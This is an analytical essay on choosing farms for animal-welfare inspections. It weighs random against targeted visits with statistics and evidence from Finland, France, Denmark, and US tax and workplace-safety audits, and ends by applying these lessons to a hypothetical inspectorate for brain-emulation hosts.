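The first 50 random visits are the most useful. Another 50 would mean missing 10 more findings, but would narrow the margin by only about 3 points. Keeping a quarter of visits random therefore seems reasonable for an inspectorate of this size, and is also the top of the range in the EU's old subsidy rules.

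Random visits would probably lose fewer findings than the table suggests, because they would replace the visits at the bottom of the inspectorate's targeted list. If those farms had a hit rate of 30%, making 50 visits random would lose only 5 findings. However, random visits take up the time of more compliant farmers. On the original figures, 40 of the 50 random farms would be compliant, compared with 30 of 50 targeted ones.

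The number of random visits matters more than their share. An inspectorate that makes 10% of its 5,000 visits random can estimate a base rate of 20% to within about 3.5 points. An inspectorate that divides 50 random visits among four species has only 12 or 13 for each, which gives a margin of error of about 23 points. It would do better to use all 50 on one species each year.

Combining several years of visits also reduces the margin of error. Four years of random visits, at 50 a year, give a margin of about 6 points if the base rate stays about the same. Detecting a change is much harder. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, the inspectorate would need about 900 random visits before the change and 900 after it, or 18 years of visits for each period.

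Finland is now moving towards more random visits. Mikkonen and colleagues report that inspectors will visit most cattle farms in the 2026 sample through stratified random selection, which divides farms into groups and draws lots within each. The authority also plans to keep raising the random share for different species from time to time, to get a better overall picture. Its targeting works best for cattle, so the change could mean a substantial loss in detection, with up to 40 fewer non-compliant cattle farms found if 2026 resembles 2025. In return, the authority will get a much better estimate of the base rate and new data for its model that don't depend on which farms the old model chose.

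### Alternatives to a fixed random share

An inspectorate could give priority to farms that have never been inspected. This would have brought an inspector to Farm B, and Finland already counts a lack of inspections as a risk signal. But this rule doesn't narrow the choice much where visits are rare. If 9,000 of 10,000 farms have never been inspected, reaching them all at 50 visits a year would take 180 years. The results also cover only previously uninspected farms, so they can't replace a random sample of all farms.

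Another option is a weighted draw, which favours riskier farms, followed by a correction. Each finding then counts for more if the farm was unlikely to come up:

estimated non-compliant farms = sum of (1 ÷ chance of a visit) over all farms with a breach

Suppose the inspectorate picks 100 farms at random from a high-risk group of 1,000 and another 100 from the remaining 9,000. It finds breaches on 40 farms in the first group and 18 in the second, a raw hit rate of 29%. But each high-risk farm had a 1 in 10 chance of a visit and each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance. Weighting the results to account for this gives an estimated 40 × 10 + 18 × 90 = 2,020 farms in breach, or about 20% of the region.

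Ensign and colleagues use the same principle to correct the policing loop. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they find there, so that frequent visits don't make the area look worse. In their simulations, the corrected system settled close to the right split.

Weighting fails if any farm has no chance of a visit, because no other farm can represent it. Weighting can also make an estimate vary widely from year to year. In the example, finding one extra breach among the low-risk farms would add 90 farms to the estimated total.

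Adaptive methods go further by updating the chances of inspection each year to balance finding breaches against learning about the whole population. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested several of these methods on data from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to measure underpayment, and has a separate programme for auditing returns likely to contain it. The researchers wanted to know whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

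Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It then groups returns with similar predictions and picks groups at random, giving those with higher predictions better odds. Every return within a chosen group has the same chance of being audited. Because the chances are known, analysts can weight the results as in the farm example. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours groups with higher predictions, and another can guarantee each group a minimum chance.

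The researchers simulated audit selection for 2006 to 2014 using the results of past random audits. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The table shows how much unpaid tax each method found and how well it estimated the average underpayment.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
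| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found nearly as much tax as the pure top-of-the-list method. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied so much that a single one could easily be wrong by a third. Adding a 10% random share to the top of the list gave slightly biased but much steadier estimates, which were closer to the truth in a typical run. Henderson and colleagues still prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because many public bodies have to produce statistically valid estimates, and averaging over several years doesn't remove bias.

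They also tried a method that favoured returns with uncertain predictions, hoping to learn more from them. It chose more high earners, whose tax was harder to predict, but found no more money than the top-of-the-list method and had a bias of about 15%.

Choosing only the highest predictions worked surprisingly well, given the danger of feedback loops. One reason may be that the mix of tax returns changes a lot from year to year, so even the top of the list included many different kinds. Farms change more slowly, and the same barn with the same keeper may stay at the top for years. Another possible reason is that every method began with two years of entirely random audits, 1,200 in all, which is more random data than many welfare inspectorates have.

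Ayaydın concludes that no single method suits every inspection plan, and the tax results support this. A large inspectorate with good statisticians could try an adaptive method. One with 200 visits would probably do better to choose 50 farms by lottery, which is easy to explain to farmers. Either way, officials should record each farm's chance of selection when they make the draw, because it may be impossible to work out later, as in Styria.

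## Does finding more violations improve animals' lives?

Finding a breach only helps the animals if something changes afterwards. Return visits suggest that many farmers fix the faults inspectors find, but most published figures measure whether farmers obeyed a rule rather than whether their animals were better off. There is little sign so far that inspections improve conditions on farms that inspectors don't visit.

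A visit can have three effects that a hit rate does not measure. The farmer may fix the fault, and other farmers may take more care because they fear a visit of their own. The authorities also learn from the results which rules farmers break most often and whether the advice or the law needs to change.

### Where a visit does the most good

The farm most likely to be in breach is often not the one where a visit would help most. For correction alone, a rough formula is:

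expected benefit = chance of a breach × harm per day × days of harm the visit prevents

The last term depends on whether the farmer will fix the breach and how long it would have lasted without a visit. Suppose 60% of farms of one kind are in breach because their barns are old, but only one owner in ten can afford repairs. Among farms of another kind, 30% are in breach because the farmers don't know about a new rule, and eight in ten of those farmers comply once told. In 100 visits to each kind, inspectors would find 60 breaches on the first, of which 6 would be fixed, and 30 on the second, of which 24 would be fixed.

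An inspectorate that ranks farms by the chance of a breach would choose the first kind. That might still be the right choice if the animals there are suffering badly enough for officials to remove them, because removal doesn't depend on the farmer's money.

Some farmers break rules because they don't know them. *Dyrevelfærd i Danmark* (2025), the yearly report of the Danish food authority (Fødevarestyrelsen), records 86 reprimands in 2024 for missing the compulsory annual vet visit, mainly to farmers with small beef herds. Many didn't know they needed one. A letter to every small beef farmer might correct more of these breaches than inspections would, and for less money.

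### What return visits find

The largest study of what happens after an inspection analysed 11,346 inspection reports on French cattle farms from 2010 to 2013 (Lomellini-Dereclenne, Miele and colleagues, 2017, *Implementation of the European legislation to protect farm animals*). Inspectors in France check each farm against a list of 32 items and then give it one of four overall grades. At first visits, 60.6% of farms were fully compliant and 7.9% were severely non-compliant, and these shares did not change significantly over the four years.

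On the 1,155 farms that inspectors visited more than once, the average compliance grade rose by 0.23 of a step between the first and second visits. The researchers conclude that inspections probably help, because first visits to other farms showed no general improvement that could explain the change.

That is reasonable, but the "other farms" were different farms each year, and nobody left a group of equally bad farms alone and checked them again later. Most farms with the worst grade get a second visit, and some of them would have looked better the second time anyway. For example, if 100 farms each have dirty water troughs on half of all days, an inspector who visits them all will find dirty troughs on about 50. When the inspector returns to those 50, about 25 will have dirty troughs. Half of the 50 farms will seem to have corrected the fault, although no farmer has changed anything.

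Inspectors also graded farms differently at second visits, giving much more weight to badly designed feeding and watering equipment and less to whether the farmer had called a vet when needed. Some of the worst farms closed before inspectors could return.

Paperwork also had a large influence on the grade. Nearly a quarter of farms lacked proper records at the first visit, and lacking them roughly quadrupled the odds of the worst grade. A farmer could therefore improve the grade by starting a logbook of deaths, illnesses and treatments, which may help the farmer care for the cows but does not itself treat them.

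Finland's results look worse. According to Mikkonen and colleagues, municipal officials made 1,604 re-inspections in 2025 to check whether keepers had obeyed earlier orders and bans, and found faults on 694 of them (43%). The rate was similar for visits prompted by suspicion (44%), but this doesn't show that the first visits achieved nothing. Suspicion-based visits include many keepers who had done nothing wrong, while officials re-inspect keepers because they have already found a problem.

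The 43% is also a share of visits, not of keepers. If nine out of ten keepers fix their faults before the first return visit and the tenth fails four in a row, 4 of the 13 re-inspections (31%) find a fault even though 90% of the keepers complied.

Denmark's food ministry announced in June 2025 that 84% of herds had corrected their violations by the first follow-up visit, as 3tres3's *Denmark* (2025) reports. Older official figures are similar. An answer to parliament by Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2023) lists 1,798 first follow-up visits after inspections made from 2018 to 2022, of which 284 (16%) led to a new sanction. Denmark introduced a second follow-up visit in 2022, and 9 of the 167 second visits after that year's inspections (5%) led to a new sanction. It abolished the second follow-up in January 2025.

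| Country | Who gets a return visit | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Most cattle farms with the worst grade, and some others | Change in overall grade | Up by 0.23 of a step |
| Finland | Keepers of any animals, after an order or ban | Visits that found any fault | 43% |
| Denmark | Herds with a sanction | First follow-up visits that led to a new sanction | 16% |

The Danish and Finnish figures in this table aren't comparable enough to show that Danish farmers are better at fixing faults than Finnish keepers. The Finnish figure counts every fault and mostly covers people whom officials visited because of a complaint. Danish inspectors can respond to a trivial breach with advice, which doesn't count as a sanction, so a farm with a small remaining fault may pass.

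The Danish figures also leave out follow-ups that never took place. Rigsrevisionen's *Kontrol med grises velfærd* (2026), the national audit office's report on pig inspections, found that the food authority had not followed up about 9% of the reviewed cases in which it had found the breach itself, and about 32% of those in which the agency that checks farm subsidies had found it.

A better test would assess the animals' condition at both the first inspection and the follow-up. In a 2024 Danish campaign, inspectors scored cattle and sheep herds green, yellow or red on signs such as thinness. If they used the same scores at follow-up visits, the authority could see whether thin cows had gained weight, as well as whether the farmer had avoided a second sanction.

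### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on how to choose which sites to inspect comes from factories and other workplaces, not farms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some inspections at random in a programme aimed at dangerous workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random assignment to measure what inspections achieve. Because chance decided which of these workplaces were inspected, the others show what would have happened without a visit, a comparison the French study lacks.

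On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries at a workplace over the next five years. This was a 9% fall, which implies about 27 serious injuries without an inspection.

The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen workplaces differently. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. It could have prevented nearly as many by simply inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries.

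The second result is encouraging because it is far easier to predict how much harm will occur than how much a visit will prevent. The two rules probably gave such similar results partly because the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries where more are expected. If a visit cuts injuries by about 9% everywhere, it prevents 4.5 at a workplace where 50 are expected and only 0.9 at one where 10 are expected, so both rules select the first workplace. The rules would produce different lists if the most dangerous workplaces were also the least likely to improve, as with the old barns in the earlier example.

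The simpler American rule ranked workplaces by the amount of harm, so its closest equivalent for farms would be a ranking by expected harm. The Finnish and Styrian rankings use the chance of a breach instead, so the American result doesn't quite show that a good risk model is enough for farms. The 9% figure doesn't apply to farms either, because it describes human injuries at workplaces that OSHA already considered dangerous.

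The method does carry over. An inspectorate that picks some farms at random could compare later deaths on those farms with deaths on eligible farms that were not picked. In a herd of 50 cows where 5% die each year, a 9% fall in deaths would save about one cow over five years. If deaths varied only by chance, about 80 visited farms would be enough to detect that difference four times out of five, given a large comparison group. Real herds differ much more, so the test would probably need several hundred. An inspectorate making 50 random visits a year would have to combine several years of results. The comparison also wouldn't measure suffering that doesn't kill.

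### Does targeting weaken deterrence?

A farmer with a clean record may work out that a targeted inspectorate is unlikely to come, and stop bothering with the rules. How much this matters depends on how much the farmer had to fear in the first place. A farmer who cared only about money would comply if:

chance of a visit × fine ≥ cost of complying

Suppose the fine for a violation is €2,000, complying costs €300 a year, and an inspectorate visits 200 of 10,000 farms at random each year. The expected fine is €40 a year, so a farmer who considers only these costs won't comply. Switching to targeted inspections would lose little deterrence in this case, because random inspections provide hardly any.

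The objection is much stronger where visits are common. Since January 2025, Denmark has aimed to inspect 20% of its pig and cattle herds each year. At that rate, with the same invented costs, the expected fine would be €400 and every farmer would comply. If targeting cut low-risk farms' chance of a visit to 10%, their expected fine would fall to €200 and those farmers would stop complying.

Fødevarestyrelsen says it makes some random visits for a similar reason, so that every herd faces some chance of an inspection. But it normally makes them only every third year for each species, and it made none to pig or cattle herds in 2024. Danish targeting has also had mixed results in the years with random visits. Inspectors imposed sanctions in 37% of targeted visits to pig herds in 2022, compared with 26% of random ones, but for cattle in 2023 the figures were 29% and 32%.

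Another reply to the objection, from enforcement theory, is that concentrating inspections on past violators can raise compliance without more visits overall or higher fines. The inspectorate puts any farm it catches breaking the rules on a watch list, visits listed farms much more often, and removes them only when they pass an inspection.

In the region with 200 visits, suppose farms on the list have a 20% chance of a visit each year. Their expected fine for violating is €400, so they comply. If the list has 500 farms, inspecting them takes 100 visits a year. The other 100 visits go to the remaining 9,500 farms, which each have about a 1% chance of a visit. These visits catch 100 violators a year, who replace the 100 farms that pass inspection and leave the list. This keeps 500 farms compliant, compared with none under the lottery.

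For farms with clean records, the expected cost of breaking the rules barely changes. Getting caught now costs them the €2,000 fine plus about five years of compliance at €300 a year, or €3,500 in total. With a 1.05% chance of being caught, the expected cost is about €37 a year, compared with €40 under the lottery. The gain is still modest, since 95% of farms go on breaking the rules.

Harsher sanctions for repeat breaches work only if inspectors return and the sanctions still apply when a farmer changes registration number. On Danish pig farms, a repeat breach within two years is supposed to bring a harsher sanction, but Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, found that the food authority doesn't usually inspect the same herd again within three years, apart from follow-ups. Producers can also avoid both the follow-up and the harsher sanction by changing their business registration number.

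The theory also fails to describe most farmers. About four in five randomly chosen Finnish farms comply. If farmers cared only about fines, nearly all would break the rules wherever visits are rare, so most must have other reasons to comply, such as habit, pride or concern for their animals. Many of those who don't comply are ill, short of money or unaware of the rule, and a higher chance of a fine does little to help them comply.

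There is little direct evidence that inspections deter violations on farms. The French results for first visits come closest to testing this, and they stayed flat for four years while inspectors visited about 1% of farms a year. Deterrence may have been too weak to detect at that rate, or better targeting may have hidden an improvement by sending inspectors to worse farms. Lomellini-Dereclenne and colleagues suggest that telling all farmers about the rules and the most serious risks could bring faster progress than inspections alone.

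### Using the results beyond the farm

Telling all farmers helps only if the authority knows what to tell them, which it can learn from inspection results. Denmark found that many calves had no teat to suck when they drank their milk, so it ran an inspection campaign on this in 2023. Compliance with the feeding and watering rules on cattle farms rose from about 76% in 2021 to 93% in 2024. By contrast, a 2024 campaign on sick and injured pigs found 79.8% compliance, hardly better than the 78.9% in a similar campaign three years earlier.

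These trends are rough because the authority changes its selection criteria from year to year. The difference is still plausible, since a farmer can buy teats once, while looking after sick pigs takes time every day. But in Finland, Mikkonen and colleagues report that neither an official calf-welfare programme nor a separate industry project had a lasting effect on inspection results.

Better targeting can't fix some of the worst problems, because an inspector who visits the right farm may still have no breach to record. About 25% of Danish piglets die within a few days of birth, up from about 17% in the early 1990s, and 95% of pigs have their tails cut, although the EU has long banned routine tail docking. Rigsrevisionen found that the food authority's rules make it easy for producers to document a need for docking, and that its guidance doesn't explain how to check breeding methods.

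## What signals could guide inspections of emulation hosts?

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its workings, and an emulation host is an organisation or person that runs emulations on computers it controls. No inspectorate for such hosts appears to exist. A new one would have even less to guide it than a farm inspectorate, because it would start with no welfare rules to enforce, no past inspection results and no list of places to visit. The evidence from farms suggests that it should begin with a register of hosts and random visits, give priority to hosts that run many minds at high speed, and leave statistical models until it has results to fit them to.

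### What have researchers emulated so far?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on a woman's diary could imitate her writing, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

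By 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) only for very small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the fly's brain predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But no model scored highly on all ten dimensions that Zanichelli and colleagues rated, and most leave out the chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had mapped in full detail was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. They had also mapped a similar-sized piece of human brain, but had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

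In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his company, Eon Systems, had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the same fly a work in progress. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation research, responded by asking for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

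In September 2026 Google and its research partners released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes the hundreds of demonstrations that followed, including a fly model connected to Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examines how these demonstrations work and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run a full loop from the senses to movement, and the fly that "plays" the rhythm game Beat Saber does so on only one track. A connectome records how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong or how slow each connection is, so programmers have to guess those values or fit them.

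An inspector couldn't tell whether a host was running an emulation only by watching how a virtual animal moved, because a model can behave realistically without being faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

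### Could an emulation suffer?

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They start from the view that experience depends on the right computational structures and processes, whatever material they run on. A faithful emulation has the same structures and processes as the brain it copies, so it should have the same kinds of experience, including pain.

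The first step is the disputed one. The philosopher John Searle argued that brains have special biological powers that a computer program lacks. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests instead that physics may set limits on copying or predicting a biological brain. Emulations could therefore have a different moral status from people, whether or not anyone can find out if they are conscious.

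An inspectorate can't wait for philosophers to agree on which mental properties emulations have. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg as saying that the best option is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, which might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers.

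This principle seems sensible for a faithful emulation of a mouse. If a mouse feels pain because of what its brain does, there is little reason to be sure the emulation feels nothing. The principle is much less persuasive for today's fly models, which leave out most of what happens in a fly's brain. Webb thinks these models are unlikely to be sentient, though they still make him uneasy.

### What would count as a breach?

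Inspectors can't record breaches until there are rules, but some proposals could become rules. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research, which tell scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. Bostrom and Shulman argue that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, or make a mind work without its consent if it is able to consent.

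They also thought in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation, and preferred that large AI organisations first appoint somebody to represent the interests of digital minds. Chomanski (2022) puts more weight on institutions, arguing that protecting vulnerable emulations depends mainly on institutional design and less on individual ethics.

Laboratory inspection is probably a better model than farm inspection, since the first emulated mammals are likely to be research subjects. If the EU's rule for laboratories applied, inspectors would have to visit at least a third of hosts each year.

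### Six candidate signals

Nobody has tested any of these signals on emulation hosts. Bostrom and Shulman have published ideas, mostly about digital minds in general, that are relevant to several of the signals, but using the signals to choose which hosts to visit is an extrapolation from farms.

| Signal at a host | Nearest farm signal | Related published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained terminations and restarts | Animal deaths | Save a mind's full state when it is terminated (Bostrom and Shulman) |
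| Gap between declared and metered computing | Late registrations | Monitor privately owned computers (Bostrom and Shulman) |
| Number and speed of running copies | Stocking density | Count copies and speed when measuring experience (Bostrom and Shulman) |
| Past violations | Past violations | None; inferred from farms |
| Outside audits | Assurance schemes | Agree on tests of success for emulations (Carboncopies) |
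| Reports by staff or emulations | Complaints | None; inferred from farms |

#### Terminations and restarts

A host that often stops an emulation and restarts it from an earlier saved state may be discarding minds that have broken down or refused to work. The inspectorate would have to divide the number of these terminations by subjective time, the time the emulations have experienced. Ten emulations running for a year at 100 times normal speed experience 1,000 years between them, so 20 terminations would be a rate of 2 per 100 subjective years. At normal speed, the same 20 terminations would be a rate of 200.

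A host's termination rate could be a poor signal because emulations also stop when computers crash, hosts install updates, or experiments end as planned. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that economic pressure could lead hosts to erase "obsolete" minds very often and replace them with more productive ones. If most hosts did this, high termination rates would be normal and would do little to identify the worst hosts. A host could also keep its rate low by leaving a distressed emulation running, much as a farmer could keep treatment figures low by leaving sick cows untreated.

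Saved final states would make the signal more useful. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of the most advanced AIs permanently store each system's full state when they terminate it, and that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on storage may be reasonable. Their aim is to let somebody later revive the systems and give them better lives. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of the stored states, much as a veterinarian examines a carcass, but they would have to do this without restarting the emulation, since running it again could repeat the suffering.

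#### Declared and metered computing

Emulating a brain takes computing power, so an inspectorate could compare the emulations a host declares with the computing power its machines use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need roughly 100 trillion calculations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A host that declares 50 mice at normal speed should therefore use about 5,000 trillion calculations a second.

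If a meter shows 15,000 trillion calculations a second, the host might be running 100 mice beyond the declared 50, or running those 50 at three times normal speed. It might also be using a more detailed model of each neuron or doing unrelated work on the same machines. Estimates for a single mouse neuron range from 0.3 million to 4 million calculations a second, so even an honest host's reading could be far from the average.

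Memory may be a better check, because the estimates differ only by a factor of two and running an emulation faster shouldn't require much more of it. Fifty mice would fill between 50 and 100 terabytes, so a host that reported fifty but used 150 terabytes for its emulations would need to explain the difference.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They note that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. A host could also split its work among several computing companies so that no single meter would record the total. Late registration of calves has been a weak signal on farms. Similarly, the inspectorate should probably give little weight to an unexplained gap in computing until it knows how often honest hosts have one.

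#### Number and speed of copies

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to speed. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people. The number of runs and their speed would show how much experience is at stake at a host, just as herd size shows how many animals a breach could affect.

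The comparison with stocking density is limited. Crowding can hurt a chicken directly, but an emulation doesn't suffer just because another copy is running on the next machine. High speed could cause harm of its own if an emulation depends on contact with people, because at 1,000 times normal speed a one-minute wait for a reply would feel like nearly 17 hours. But many fast copies could also be doing well, so this signal is better for judging how much harm a breach would do than for predicting whether there is one.

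#### Past violations

On farms, earlier breaches are among the best predictors of new ones. They may be weaker predictors at emulation hosts, because replacing software is much quicker than rebuilding a barn. A host that had broken the rules could also close and reopen under a new name, as Danish pig producers can escape harsher sanctions by changing their registration number. The inspectorate would need records on the people in charge and the hardware as well as the company.

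Unlike farms, emulation hosts can run copies of the same animal, so a welfare problem found at one host may also exist at others. If 40 hosts run copies of the same emulated mouse and inspectors find that a software fault keeps one copy in constant pain, they have good reason to check the other 39 hosts. The inspectorate should therefore record which brain scan and software version each host uses.

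#### Outside audits

Membership of an audit scheme might predict compliance at hosts as well as it did on British farms. It would probably predict severe suffering less well, as was the case on those farms. A host that pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one.

Auditors would first need an agreed way to test how faithful an emulation is, which Carboncopies asked for after the announcement about the fly. Companies now gain attention by claiming that their models are emulations. If emulations were subject to inspection, companies would have a reason to describe a faithful emulation as a mere simulation.

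#### Reports by staff and emulations

Complaints lead farm inspectors to far more suffering than random visits do, so reports from staff could be the most valuable of the six signals. The public can see animals in a field but not in a closed pig shed, and it can't see into a computer either. Inspectors would therefore depend on the engineers, who would need protection from dismissal. Staff reports would not cover a person running emulations alone at home.

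Unlike a cow, an emulated human could also complain. But a lack of complaints would be very weak evidence that all was well, because the host controls what the emulation can send and to whom. The host could also delete an emulation that complained, or restore it to a state from before it had any reason to. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, because somebody could engineer a mind to consent, or make huge numbers of copies of an unusually compliant one.

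False complaints are a problem too, since a chatbot trained on somebody's diary could write a convincing plea for help. An inspectorate could give emulations a direct channel that the host can't read or block, and check what kind of system sent each message before drawing conclusions from it.

### What can 15 visits show?

A new inspectorate would have no past inspections to fit a model to. Suppose it has a register of 300 hosts and makes 15 random visits in its first year, and none of them finds a violation. If a share p of hosts is in breach and inspectors always notice, the chance of this result is approximately:

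chance of no findings = (1 − p)^15

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

Up to about 18% of hosts, or more than 50 of the 300, could therefore still be breaking the rules. The first year's evidence would be far too weak for a minister to announce that hosts were obeying them.

If the inspectorate made 15 random visits a year and still found nothing, the limit would fall to about 10% after two years and 5% after four. This assumes that hosts don't change much in the meantime, which may be unrealistic for software.

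The limit is also too low if inspectors miss breaches. Farm inspectors have overlooked dogs without water, and the first inspectors of emulations would have to look for signs that nobody has learned to recognise. If they noticed only half of all breaches, up to about 36% of hosts could be in breach despite 15 clean visits.

None of this covers hosts that aren't on the register. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a model of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly's nervous system, running at 1.46 times real speed on a PC with an ordinary gaming graphics card. The model is probably not a faithful emulation, but it shows how little equipment a small brain needs. A random draw from the register would miss such a PC if it were unregistered. If there were 60 unregistered hosts and all of them broke the rules, nearly a third of all hosts could be in breach even after a first year of inspections that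 found no breaches.

### A sequence for a new inspectorate

The first step is to register hosts, because every later step depends on having a list of them. Each host could declare which species it emulates, how detailed its models are, how many copies it runs and how fast, where its hardware is, and who is responsible.

The inspectorate would also need a threshold for registration. Without one, it could spend its first year visiting people who run fly models on desktop computers. It could reasonably start by requiring registration for models of mammals and for unusually faithful models of smaller animals.

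Large hosts should be easier to find than small ones. On the estimates above, holding one mouse brain in memory would take four to seven of the largest AI chips of 2025, and a host with 1,000 emulated mice would need thousands. The inspectorate could ask companies that sell or rent out computing on that scale to report those customers. It would have to rely mostly on tips to find smaller hosts.

The second step is to begin visits, some random and others chosen by experts. An inspectorate that can make 60 visits a year could assign 15 at random and let a panel of experts choose the other 45, using a simple points score based on a few of the signals above. The panel should record its reasons and each host's chance of selection before the visits.

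If 10% of hosts are in breach and the experts achieve a lift of 2, the random visits should find one or two breaches a year and the expert-chosen visits about nine. There is about a one in five chance that all 15 random visits find nothing in a given year, so the inspectorate would need several years of results to know whether its experts choose better than chance.

The third step, fitting a model, has to wait until there are enough recorded breaches. By a common rule of thumb, a logistic regression needs at least ten breaches for each signal, so a model with six signals would need about 60. At ten or eleven breaches a year, collecting them would take nearly six years. Using only breaches found in the 15 random visits, it would take 40 years. Even the Styrian farm model, which was fitted to far more breaches, gave quite uncertain results.

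By then the inspectorate might not need a model. At sixty visits a year, inspectors could reach all 300 hosts in five years without repeat visits. A rotation, with extra visits after serious complaints, could work about as well as a prediction based on a few dozen breaches. If the inspectorate did fit a model, it should still keep the random visits.

Inspections could also become much cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a host's computers, reports whether anything criminal is happening and then discards its memories of the inspection. The host's legitimate secrets would stay private, and anyone could check how the inspector works if its source code were public. If such an inspector worked and cost little to copy, it could visit every registered host. Choosing which hosts to inspect would then matter much less, though the inspectorate would still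 have to find the unregistered ones.

### Which host first?

The case for ranking by expected harm is stronger for hosts than for farms, because hosts can differ so much in size. The earlier formula for farms needs two more terms, one for speed and one for the chance that the emulations can suffer at all:

expected harm = chance of a breach × chance of sentience × severity × copies × speed × days

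In an invented example, Host A runs ten emulated mice at normal speed and has a 40% chance of a breach. Host B runs 1,000 of the same mice at 100 times normal speed and has a 2% chance. If a breach would affect every mouse at a host and be equally severe at both, the expected number of mouse-days affected per calendar day is 0.4 × 10 × 1 = 4 at Host A and 0.02 × 1,000 × 100 = 2,000 at Host B. Inspectors should visit Host B first, even though 49 out of 50 visits to hosts like it would find no breach.

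This ranking depends on whether identical copies count separately, as Bostrom and Shulman hold. If they count only once and Host B's 1,000 mice all have exactly the same experiences, its figure falls to 0.02 × 100 = 2. Host A would then rank first, provided its ten mice have different experiences. In practice, copies that receive different inputs soon diverge, so this objection will often not apply.

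Giving every host an equal chance of a visit is a poor way to check the largest ones. A host with 90% of all the subjective time in the country would have only a 5% chance of being among the 15 visited. The inspectorate could visit the few largest hosts every year and draw lots among the rest. It could also make each host's chance in every draw proportional to its subjective time. Finding no breaches in 15 visits would then be evidence that hosts in breach account for no more than about 18% of subjective time, whatever share of hosts they make up. But a host could lower its chance of a visit by declaring fewer copies or a lower speed, so this would only work with reliable metering.

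The speed of emulations also limits what yearly visits can do. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation in pain from Friday evening to Sunday evening would suffer for more than five subjective years. Hosts that run fast emulations would therefore need automatic alarms that can pause an emulation within seconds, and inspectors would spend much of a visit checking that the alarms work.
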